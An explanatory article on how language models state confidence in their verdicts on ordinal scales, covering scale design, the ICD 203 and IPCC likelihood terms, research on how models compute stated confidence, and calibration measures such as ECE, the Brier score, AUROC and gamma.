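# Confidence ratings in AI verdicts: calibration of ordinal scales and the neutral midpoint

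## Verdicts, confidence and ordered scales

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can judge whether a claim is true and state how sure they are. Researchers and companies often ask for this confidence rating as a point on a short ordered scale, such as a number from 1 to 7 or a label between "false" and "true". The rating helps a user only if it tracks how often the model is right, and the design of the scale affects the model's answers.

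Take the claim "Rome lies further north than New York City", which is true by a little over one degree of latitude. A user can put it to a model in two formats. In the two-step format the model answers "true" or "false" and then rates its certainty from 1, "not at all certain", to 7, "completely certain". In the single-scale format it gives one number from 1, "certainly false", to 7, "certainly true". A perfectly consistent judge would answer like this:

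| What the judge believes | Two-step format | Single scale |
|---|---|---|
| Sure the claim is true | "true", 7 | 7 |
| Leans towards true | "true", 3 | 5 |
| Has no idea | either verdict, 1 | 4 |
| Leans towards false | "false", 3 | 3 |
| Sure the claim is false | "false", 7 | 1 |

The *verdict* is the answer to the question, here "true" or "false". The *confidence rating* is the model's own statement, on a scale, of how sure it is of that verdict. The two-step format records them separately. The single scale combines them in one number, whose side of the midpoint gives the verdict and whose distance from the midpoint gives the confidence. The single scale is also coarser, with seven possible answers compared with fourteen in the two-step format, and an answer of 4, the midpoint, gives no verdict.

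Both formats use an *ordinal scale*, meaning one whose points have an order but no known spacing. The certainty scale is *one-sided*, running from none of something to the full amount, while the true–false scale is *two-sided*, running between opposites. Survey researchers call these unipolar and bipolar scales, but they don't all define the terms the same way. Menold and Bogner (2016), in *Design of Rating Scales in Questionnaires*, note that some classify a scale by whether the thing measured has a conceivable opposite, and others by whether the printed numbers run below zero.

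The *midpoint* is the middle position of any scale with an odd number of points, whatever its label. On the certainty scale, 4 means middling certainty about a verdict the model has already given. On the true–false scale, 4 leans towards neither true nor false, which can itself mean more than one thing. A *neutral option* is an answer whose label favours neither side. It is often, but not always, the midpoint. On a four-label scale of "false", "cannot tell", "probably true" and "true", the neutral option comes second and there is no midpoint. A *balanced scale* has the same number of labels, of matching strength, on each side of the neutral option. The four-label scale is unbalanced because it has two labels on the true side and one on the false side.

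The American psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the best-known balanced scale in *A technique for the measurement of attitudes* (1932). Its five options ran from "strongly disapprove" through "undecided" to "strongly approve". Later questionnaires mostly replaced approval with agreement, and "Likert scale" became a loose name for almost any set of ordered options. Likert used "scale" to mean the combined score from a set of statements, usually eight or more, so that a careless answer to one of them mattered little. A model that rates its certainty about a claim once produces only a single item, so there are no other answers to average it with.

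### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Of the verdicts a well-calibrated judge gives with 80% confidence, about 80% are correct. *Discrimination* is the degree to which correct verdicts get higher confidence ratings than wrong ones. A judge can have any one of these without the other two.

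Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each judge 100 true-or-false claims. Ana gets 95 right but says "60% sure" every time, which is 35 points too low and doesn't show which five verdicts are wrong. Ben tosses a coin, gets 50 right and says "50% sure" every time. Ben is perfectly calibrated, but the verdicts and ratings are useless. Cleo also gets 50 right, and says "90% sure" for each correct verdict and "80% sure" for each mistake. Someone who knew this pattern could separate Cleo's right answers from the wrong ones without error, but taking the percentages at face value would lead them to expect about 85 correct answers instead of 50.

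Language models show milder versions of the same splits. *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025) asked models factual questions about software development and had them state their confidence after each answer. Every model's accuracy rose with its stated confidence but stayed well below it, so the models resemble Cleo, though less strongly. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 leading models and found that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with honest odds, and so worse than Ben would have.

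### Why a rating is not yet a probability

An ordinal scale gives no basis for converting a certainty of 6 out of 7 to a percentage such as 86% (6/7). The order of the points guarantees only that 6 expresses more certainty than 5, and the step between them may cover two percentage points of belief or twenty. An average of ordinal ratings is hard to interpret because averaging assumes equal steps. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), a study of model-written answers to cybersecurity surveys, therefore combines repeated answers on Likert-type scales by taking the median, which depends only on order.

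A rating gets its meaning from the rater's *cutpoints*, the degrees of belief at which the rater moves from one label to the next. Suppose two judges both think it 85% likely that their verdict on Rome is right. One divides the range from 50% to 100% into seven equal parts and answers 5. The other answers 7 for anything above 80%. Although they hold the same belief, a reader who sees only the ratings will conclude that the second judge is much surer than the first.

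The range in that example starts at 50%, the odds of a coin toss, because a judge who thought "true" less likely than not would have answered "false". With four possible answers, the minimum is 25%. So even the bottom of the scale, which looks like the one fixed point, depends on the number of possible answers.

Researchers often choose how to convert verdict labels into numbers. In *MArgE* (2025), a system that checks claims by combining arguments from several models, a model picks a label and the researchers' table converts it to a number: 0.95 for "true", 0.75 for "probably true", 0.25 for "probably false" and 0.05 for "false". These values may work well in the system, but only a comparison with the facts can show whether three quarters of the claims labelled "probably true" are true.

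Asking a model directly for a probability removes the need for a table that converts ratings to probabilities, but its answers may still not behave like probabilities. The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1. Imel and Qi (2026), in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 2,304 situations from a simulated social network. They asked about each claim and its negation in separate requests, and for the negation they also reversed every probability shown to the model. The paired answers summed to 1.18 on average. A model that always answers 0.5 would pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that a model's answers are informative.

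### Two scales that tie words to numbers

Verbal labels are no more reliable than numeric ones. Menold and Bogner cite evidence that the percentages people attach to terms such as "unlikely" and "possible" vary strongly from study to study. Institutions that communicate uncertainty faced this problem long before it arose with language models. According to a CIA article, the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented in January 1976 with printing percentages beside the judgments in two of its major product lines. The more common remedy today is to keep the words and publish the range of percentages each one covers.

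Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) does this for US intelligence analysts. Its current list of terms appears in *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own seven-term scale, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*.

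| Position | ICD 203 term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost no chance | 1–5% | exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| 2 | very unlikely | 5–20% | very unlikely | 0–10% |
| 3 | unlikely | 20–45% | unlikely | 0–33% |
| 4 | roughly even chance | 45–55% | about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| 5 | likely | 55–80% | likely | 66–100% |
| 6 | very likely | 80–95% | very likely | 90–100% |
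| 7 | almost certain | 95–99% | virtually certain | 99–100% |

Both scales are two-sided and balanced in their words and numbers, but the middle term covers 10 percentage points in ICD 203 and 33 in the IPCC scale. A climate scientist using the IPCC scale would call both a 40% and a 60% chance "about as likely as not", while an intelligence analyst using ICD 203 would call the first "unlikely" and the second "likely". The ICD 203 ranges sit end to end, so a probability between 1% and 99% has one term, or two at a boundary. The IPCC's outer ranges are nested, so an author may call a 95% chance either "likely" or "very likely". A reader who sees position 5 on an unlabelled seven-point scale cannot tell which of these schemes, if either, the rater had in mind.

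Both institutions distinguish confidence from likelihood. An IPCC confidence level, from "very low" to "very high", sums up the quality of the evidence and the agreement about it, and Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability. They also tell authors not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, analysts struggled to apply the guidance because ICD 203 never defined its confidence levels. A model's confidence rating is closer to what these bodies call likelihood, because it concerns the chance that a verdict is correct.

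The same device works in a prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) showed models a four-option question with their own earlier answer and asked them to rate their confidence using one of ten verbal classes, each printed with its probability range. The classes run from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Because the number of classes is even, there is no midpoint, and a model near 50% has to choose between "Less than even" and "Better than even". The bottom two classes make sense only if the model no longer rates its earlier answer as the most likely, since the most likely of four options has at least a 25% chance of being right.

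Printed probability ranges define what each label is supposed to mean, but a rater can still misuse them. Events rated "likely" may turn out to happen 90% of the time, or only 40%.

### Where models give such ratings

Fact-checking is the closest real counterpart to the Rome example. Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks* reports a 2026 test in which the fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading models 1,000 claims from its users. Each model chose a verdict from "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" and "False", then rated its certainty from 1 to 10. The prompt defined "Mixed" as a claim with both accurate and inaccurate elements, so a model could be completely certain that a claim was mixed. Models could not abstain, so the certainty rating was the place to express doubt, but 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. Ratings so close together give readers limited help in picking out the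 verdicts that need a second look. Other tests use finer scales. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes one in which 15 models had to match the ratings that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact gave more than 6,000 claims, using its six labels from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

Scientists who review a body of research use models to screen titles and abstracts for relevant studies, and their tools use both of the formats described at the start of this section. *Leveraging LLMs for Title and Abstract Screening for Systematic Review* (2025) prompts the model for a decision, "include" or "exclude", and a confidence from 0 to 1. The *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) collects only the probability that the study belongs in the review. Under the first format, 0.1 means very low confidence in the decision, whereas in the plugin it means high confidence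 that the study is irrelevant. The plugin's users set a probability threshold with a slider, and studies that score above it are kept. A lower threshold misses fewer relevant studies but leaves more to read by hand.

For grading, *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) similarly proposes accepting a model's high-confidence grades automatically and sending the rest to a person. *CHiLLER* (2026), a grading system for short answers, applied such a threshold to 180 test answers from a university course. It passed 29 answers to the teacher, which included 9 of the 12 large grading errors, and accepted the other three errors automatically.

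Models also fill in rating scales that don't measure confidence. An *LLM judge* is a language model that rates or grades claims, texts or other models' outputs, and many LLM judges score only quality. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026), LLM judges rated generated texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and fluency because there were too many to score by hand. Survey researchers also ask models to answer questionnaires in place of people, for instance to try out questions before a real study. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that such answers increasingly feed into business and policy decisions. An opinion has no correct answer, so calibration in the sense above does not apply. Researchers instead check whether the simulated answers match those of real respondents. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert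 Ratings* (2025) notes that models' answers given directly as numbers tend to spread far less than people's.

When a question has a correct answer, what a user needs from a confidence rating depends on how they use it. A teacher who only wants the doubtful grades on top of the pile needs discrimination, and Cleo's ratings would serve perfectly. Someone who uses a "90% sure" rating to decide whether to check a medical claim needs calibration as well. That reader currently has reason to discount the number. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a preregistered study of commercial models, Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The excess was largest on hard tasks, while on the easiest ones the models were underconfident.

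## How a language model arrives at a rating

A language model writes a confidence rating the same way it writes the rest of its reply, one *token* at a time. A token is a piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

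In the Rome example, the text so far contains the claim, the description of the seven-point certainty scale and the model's verdict, "true". If the model follows the instructions, nearly all the probability for the next token falls on the digits 1 to 7. The software either always picks the most likely digit (*greedy decoding*) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (*sampling*). On a scale up to 100, a rating such as 85 can take two tokens, and choosing "8" first rules out most of the scale.

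Finally, a short program searches the reply for the number, but this can fail. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, asked five models to write a percentage after the label "Probability:". One, Llama-3-8B, left out the label in about three quarters of its replies, and the researchers had to discard those.

### What the likeliest digit hides

Suppose a model has answered "true" to two claims and is about to rate its certainty. These are invented probabilities for the next token:

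| Certainty rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A | 0% | 0% | 1% | 2% | 7% | 80% | 10% |
| Claim B | 5% | 10% | 15% | 12% | 18% | 35% | 5% |

Greedy decoding gives 6 for both claims, however often the user asks. With sampling, 100 requests about claim A would produce about 80 sixes and almost no ratings below 5, while 100 about claim B would produce about 35 sixes and about 30 ratings of 3 or lower. *TrustJudge* (2025) states formally that two different sets of probabilities with the same peak always get the same score. Verdicts lose information too, because under greedy decoding a model prints "yes" whether it gives that answer a probability of 51% or 99%. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) therefore uses the probability, rather than the printed word, as its baseline.

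The spread of probability across the digits carries information that the most likely digit alone leaves out. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had LLM judges score pairs of texts from 1 to 9, where the better text in each pair was already known. When the most likely digit was taken as the score, GPT-4o tied the two texts in 17% of pairs and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 35%. In those ties, the probability-weighted average of the digits favoured the better text 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama, where chance would give 50%. These scores measured quality rather than confidence, but a judge produces a confidence rating by the same steps.

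The 80% in the table is the probability that the next token will be "6", not the model's confidence in claim A. A model could put 99% on the digit "2" and so report low certainty very consistently. The 80% is also different from the token probability of the verdict, which is the probability the model gave to the word "true" one step earlier. Researchers often use the verdict's probability as a second measure of confidence, alongside the rating the model states.

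### What shapes the digit

A language model has partly formed its rating before it writes it. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced this process in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind. At every token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers called *activations*. The researchers took the activations at the line break just after an answer with a low rating and copied them to the same place after an answer with a high rating. This lowered the high rating, even though the text of that question and answer hadn't changed. Copying in the opposite direction raised the low rating.

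They also ran a version with a scale from 0 to 9 and cut the link between that line break and the position where the digit appears. This changed the digit in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% when they cut the link to the next token instead. Cutting the links to the question and answer changed the digit no more often than that control did. The model therefore seems to evaluate its answer as it finishes writing it, store the result, and retrieve it when giving the rating.

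That evaluation differs from the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the stored activations explained 38%. The ratings were moderately informative. On the 0–9 scale, a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one 68% of the time, counting ties as half. This is an AUROC, a measure of discrimination, of 0.68, and uninformative ratings would score 0.5.

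Training text contains many ratings written by people, and a model may also reproduce the common ones, such as round numbers, whatever the question. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated which training examples most influenced a model's stated confidence. They compared examples on the same subject as the question with examples that only contained similar talk of confidence. In OLMo2-13B, the subject examples had more influence in 78 comparisons for every 100 in which they had less. In the smaller OLMo2-7B, the figure was 142. The researchers acknowledge that single influence estimates are noisy, but the difference suggests that some models learn how people express confidence more than when confidence is justified. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language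 Models*, cite evidence that later training on people's ratings of chatbot answers pushes stated confidence further towards the top of the scale.

The wording of a prompt can change the rating even when the facts stay the same. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin, a model gives 90% confidence that the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born in 1980 and, in a separate request, 90% that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility, a readiness to accept a claim because someone has presented it. Kim and Kang found that confidence also depends on the form of a correct answer. On trivia questions with several acceptable answers, models' stated confidence averaged 11 points higher for the standard form than for the first listed alternative. Across all their datasets, it was only 6 points higher for the standard correct answer than for a plausible wrong one.

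The model also bases its next token on any reasoning it has already written. When Wang and colleagues told GPT-4o to explain itself briefly before scoring, the standard deviation of its score probabilities fell by about 60% on one of their two test sets. They interpret this as the model committing to one line of argument, which removes its initial uncertainty from the score. If so, repeatedly sampling the final digit after the same explanation would miss most of that uncertainty, and capturing it would require sampling different explanations too.

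In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma forced DeepSeek R1-32B to reason at length before its final answer. Its stated confidence became a much better guide to whether the answer was correct, even on simple factual questions. They suggest that the extra text lets the model explore other possible answers.

### Information that does not reach the rating

A model's confidence rating can leave out much of the information in its activations about whether an answer is correct. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, gave 1,000 trivia questions to Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller relative of the model that Kumaran and colleagues studied, and asked for a percentage confidence after each answer. The model got 57% right but stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of cases, and its ratings barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.554). Cacioli then fitted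 *linear probes*, which use a weighted sum of activations to predict whether an answer is correct, and the best one reached an AUROC of 0.837 on the same questions.

Miao and Ungar looked for a reason in the geometry of the activations. They tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Llama, Qwen and Mistral) on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions. They had each model answer every question 50 times and fitted a probe to predict the share of correct answers. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the true share, using only activations from before the model began to answer. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked only for its confidence.

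Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity compares two directions: it is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity between the accuracy and stated-confidence directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B, so how far the activations lie along one direction is almost no help in predicting how far they lie along the other. The confidence direction affects what the model writes. By subtracting or adding it, the researchers varied Mistral's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%.

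They conclude that the model has the information but doesn't express it in its rating. In a further experiment that supports this, they used the accuracy probe to set how far to push the confidence direction on each question. Mistral's *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers, fell from 35 percentage points to 3. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also points to the step where the model turns internal information into a rating. In Llama-3-8B, correct answers and many wrong ones ended up in the same high-confidence group, and training helped mainly by changing how the late layers turn activations into a rating.

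The claim that the two directions are unrelated needs some qualification. When Miao and Ungar computed them by a second method, as differences between group averages, the similarity was +0.26 with a prompt for a rating alone and −0.63 with a prompt for a rating and a solution. They call this drop "reasoning contamination", which is misleading because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The combined prompt also put the rating before the solution, so the instruction to solve the problem was enough to cause the change. Also, their models rated whether they *could* solve a problem, which is a different task from rating a verdict already given.

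In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied ratings of answers already given. They tested two models of about 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on three sets of factual questions, with confidence rated from 0 to 99. For questions a model had answered wrongly but confidently, they replaced the wrong answer in the text with the right one and measured how the model's preference for high numbers (70 to 99) over low ones (0 to 30) changed. When that preference dropped sharply, they traced which parts of the network accounted for the difference.

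A small set of parts, mostly in the middle and late layers, produced most of the preference for high numbers. Cutting 3,000 connections, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of that preference on the two datasets where this was tested. Much the same parts were involved across datasets, so the preference is probably not a quirk of one kind of question.

In one control experiment, the researchers replaced Qwen's answers with the correct one, a plausible wrong one or something unrelated. For example, Qwen had answered "architect" when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, and the replacements were "politician", "priest" and "board game". The preference for high numbers fell by 8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 units respectively. The circuit therefore raises confidence in the answer the model itself gave, and it makes little difference whether the replacement is true. This control covered one model and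 one dataset.

Replacing the activations of Llama's ten most important parts with fixed averages cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.570 to 0.018 on one set of trivia questions, but only from 0.171 to 0.166 on exam questions. The large improvement on trivia is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when a model gets most questions wrong, lowering every rating improves calibration without separating right answers from wrong ones.

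These results are compatible with the finding that Gemma 3 27B stores an evaluation of its answer, because a stored evaluation can determine the rating and still only partly track correctness. Gemma 3 27B is also several times larger than the models in the other studies. Nobody has yet shown that the same circuits or directions exist in today's leading commercial systems.

### The same answer in a different context

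The evidence conflicts on whether an answer's token probability is a better choice than stated confidence, which may leave out useful information. On mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar found that token probability missed accuracy by 68 to 75 points, compared with 15 to 36 points for stated confidence. In Cacioli's test, a measure based on the probabilities of the first answer token had an AUROC of 0.701 and easily beat stated confidence. The first result measures calibration and the second measures discrimination, but Kim and Kang identified another reason why such comparisons disagree.

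They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba, and four question sets: TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and MMLU. That made 20 combinations. Each model gave a short answer and a probability that it was correct. The researchers then held the answer, the stated confidence and the judgment of correctness fixed, and changed only the text in front of the answer when they read its token probability. In one context that text was just the question. In the other it was the full prompt that had produced the answer, including the request for a probability. These are averages over the 20 combinations:

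| Measure | After the question alone | After the full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.149 | 0.732 |
| AUROC of token probability | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.702 |

For the same answers, stated confidence appears to discriminate better than the model's probabilities if a researcher reads those probabilities after the question alone, but worse if the researcher uses the full prompt. The gap between the two kinds of confidence in calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.304 after the question alone, and switching to the full prompt changed it by 0.287. For discrimination (AUROC), the gap was 0.145 and the change was 0.189. Counting only clear reversals, the better measure changed in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC. Four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed shifts at least as large.

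The instruction to give only a short answer accounted for about half of the rise in AUROC along the tested path, while the request for a probability accounted for almost none. A likely explanation is that a model given only a question may start its reply with a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability even when the model knows the answer well.

So a claim that one kind of confidence is better calibrated holds only for the prompt, type of answer and measure used to test it. The problem may be smaller for verdicts picked from a fixed list. When Kim and Kang turned two of the datasets into multiple-choice questions, ECE shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the five models, and the measure that scored better on AUROC stayed the same. For the fifth model, Qwen3.5-9B, the shifts were 0.343 and 0.148. Kim and Kang didn't test true-or-false verdicts or models that reason before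 answering.

They advise reading token probabilities in the prompt that will be used and publishing that prompt in full. A team that sends every answer with a token probability below 0.5 to a human reviewer could end up sending a very different set of answers if it read the probabilities after the question alone.

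## How to test whether an ordinal scale is calibrated

Researchers can apply three tests to a set of ratings, each stricter than the last. The first is whether verdicts with higher ratings are correct more often. The second applies when the scale prints a probability range beside each label, as ICD 203 does, and checks whether the share of correct verdicts at each label falls inside that range. The third is whether the ratings match probabilities that an analyst assigned afterwards and the model never saw. For example, the analyst might spread the ratings 1 to 7 evenly between 0% and 100%.

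A 1-to-7 scale with no stated probabilities can be tested only on whether higher ratings go with higher accuracy. If verdicts rated 7 are correct less often than verdicts rated 5, the ratings are misleading whatever the numbers are taken to mean. But if verdicts rated 5 are correct 70% of the time, nobody can say whether that is too high or too low, because nobody told the model what 5 should mean. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) makes this point about people. A confidence of "4" means little outside its own experiment, whereas a researcher can check a stated probability of 0.7 against how often the person is right. If an analyst later assigns a probability to each rating and these probabilities don't match how often the verdicts are correct, the fault may lie in the model's ratings or in the analyst's assignments.

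The labels at the ends of the scale reduce this freedom a little. "Completely certain" almost has to mean 100% or very close to it. "Not at all certain" could mean a 0% chance of being right, or 50% if the verdict is a pure guess.

### One set of verdicts, two readings

Suppose a model gives 700 true-or-false verdicts and rates its certainty in each from 1 to 7. The last two columns show the probability each rating stands for if an analyst spreads the scale evenly from 0% to 100% (the zero-based reading) or from 50% to 100% (the chance-based reading).

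| Rating | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Zero-based reading | Chance-based reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 33% | 67% |
| 4 | 60 | 36 | 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 150 | 105 | 70% | 67% | 83% |
| 6 | 250 | 200 | 80% | 83% | 92% |
| 7 | 200 | 180 | 90% | 100% | 100% |

The ratings meet the demand about order, since accuracy never falls as the rating rises. Testing them against either set of probabilities requires a measure of the mismatch, and the most common is the expected calibration error (ECE):

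ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |accuracy − confidence|

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. Here each rating forms one group. On the zero-based reading, the gap at rating 4 is 10 percentage points and has a weight of 60/700. The weighted gaps for all seven ratings add up to an ECE of 0.074. On the chance-based reading, the ECE is 0.116.

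The direction of the error also depends on which reading the analyst chooses after collecting the answers. At rating 5, where 70% of answers were correct, the model looks slightly underconfident on the zero-based reading (67% stated) and clearly overconfident on the chance-based one (83% stated). At rating 4, the midpoint, 60% were correct, so the model looks underconfident on the zero-based reading (50% stated) and overconfident on the chance-based one (75% stated).

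The zero-based reading has the lower ECE, but that doesn't make it right. On that reading, a consistent judge would switch to the other verdict rather than give a rating of 1, 2 or 3. The chance-based reading makes better sense of the scale but fits these answers worse. An analyst who chooses whichever table fits best is in effect correcting the ratings, and then needs fresh answers to test the result.

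Published studies make this choice too, often in a single line of the methods. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked models for confidence on scales of various lengths and converted every rating by the zero-based rule. One of their question sets had four options per question, so a model that guessed and correctly reported "no confidence at all" would be given an error of 25 points. One of their scales ran from 60 to 100, and the prompt defined 60 as no confidence at all. A rating of 90 therefore became 0.75, even if it was meant as 90%.

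Giving each label one exact probability may be too simple. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) argue that people use a phrase such as "high confidence" for a range of probabilities, and that different people understand it differently. They represent each phrase as a probability distribution taken from surveys, so "maybe" is centred on 50% but extends well to either side. An answer of "maybe" then counts partly towards several groups in the ECE sum. Because the surveys record how readers understand the phrases, this version of the test measures how far the answers would mislead a typical reader, without assuming what the model meant.

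ECE has weaknesses even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall into the same group. Treating all 700 verdicts as one group would cut the zero-based ECE from 0.074 to 0.007, because average confidence (78.1%) is close to overall accuracy (77.4%). With seven ratings, each rating is a natural group, but on a scale from 0 to 100 the analyst has to choose the groups. Dai and Wang computed ECE twice for GPT-5.2's ratings on one question set, and got 0.082 with ten groups of equal width and 0.051 with ten groups holding equal numbers of answers.

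ECE also ignores discrimination, so Ben the coin-tosser has a perfect ECE of zero.

### The Brier score

The Brier score works on each verdict separately and so needs no groups:

Brier score = average of (f − c)²

Here f is the stated probability that the verdict is correct, and c is 1 if it is and 0 if not. The best score is 0, and a judge that always states 50% scores 0.25. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, so a judge gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to the verdict being correct. If the verdict is correct with probability p, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The judge controls only the first term, which is smallest when f equals p.

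*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. In its simulation of 100,000 questions of randomly varying difficulty, half of all answers were correct. A forecaster who said 50% every time had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.00, the same as one who knew exactly which answers were right. Their Brier scores were 0.25 and 0.00, respectively.

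The price is that the Brier score mixes several qualities in one number. Fleming and Lau set out a standard way of splitting it:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is the variance of the outcomes, which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy). C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. R, or *resolution*, is how much accuracy varies between groups, and a larger R lowers the Brier score. For the 700 verdicts, O is 0.175 and R is 0.012 on either reading. C is 0.011 on the zero-based reading and 0.014 on the chance-based one, which gives Brier scores of 0.173 and 0.177.

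A forecaster who ignored the ratings and said 77.4% every time would score 0.175. The ratings are therefore slightly better than no ratings at all on one reading and slightly worse on the other. This result depends on the analyst's table as much as on the model. If each rating stood for its actual accuracy, from 50% up to 90%, C would be zero and the score would drop to 0.163.

The three judges from the first section show how far apart the measures can be.

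| Judge | Stated confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | always 60% | 95% | 0.35 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Ben | always 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Cleo | 90% when right, 80% when wrong | 50% | 0.45 | 0.325 | 1.00 |

Ana has the best Brier score mainly because she is right so often. Cleo has the worst Brier score and the worst ECE, despite perfect discrimination.

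### Measures that use only the order

The last column of that table, AUROC, takes no account of what the ratings mean as probabilities. It compares the rating of every correct verdict with that of every wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs where the correct verdict has the higher rating + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

The 542 correct and 158 wrong verdicts in the example form 85,636 pairs of one correct and one wrong verdict. The correct verdict has the higher rating in 47,774 pairs and the lower rating in 18,524, and the other 19,338 are ties. That gives an AUROC of 0.67, where 0.5 means uninformative ratings and 1 means perfect separation. The AUROC is the same on both readings because it depends only on the order of the ratings, which makes it suitable for a bare 1 to 7 scale.

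AUROC is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, the analyst plots the share of correct verdicts rated at or above each possible threshold against the share of wrong verdicts rated at or above it. In the example, a user who accepted only verdicts rated 6 or 7 would keep 70% of the correct ones and 44% of the wrong ones. AUROC is the area under the line joining these points, so it averages over all thresholds. A user who has settled on one threshold may care more about the point for that threshold.

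Goodman and Kruskal's *gamma* is an older rank measure, which psychologists still use widely. It uses the same pairs but drops the ties:

gamma = (C − D) ÷ (C + D)

In this formula, C is the number of *concordant* pairs, where the correct verdict has the higher rating, and D is the number of *discordant* pairs, where it has the lower one. Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and for the 700 verdicts it is 0.44. Higham and Higham (2018) prove in *New improved gamma* that gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1 when there are no ties. The example has many ties, and 2 × AUROC − 1 is only 0.34.

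Ties become more common as a scale gets shorter, so gamma can make a cruder scale look better. Suppose an analyst merges ratings 1 to 5 into "low" and 6 and 7 into "high". The new ratings hold less information, yet gamma rises from 0.44 to 0.49, while AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.63. The problem can be more extreme for models that nearly always give top ratings. Suppose 90 correct verdicts are all rated 7, while nine of 10 wrong verdicts are rated 7 and the other is rated 6. No wrong verdict has a higher rating than a correct one, so gamma is 1, its maximum. AUROC is 0.55, which better reflects how little the ratings help.

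AUROC errs in the other direction on short scales. It comes out too low because joining a few points with straight lines cuts off area that a finer scale would include. Higham and Higham simulated both errors with scales of 6, 10 and 101 points. Computing gamma from the area under the curve came closer to the true value than the usual formula did in 31 of 36 conditions.

Fleming and Lau recommend AUROC over gamma because, in theory, a general tendency to give high or low ratings doesn't affect it. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of people's answers to two-choice tasks. But when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident, AUROC tended to rise and gamma to fall, both by moderate amounts.

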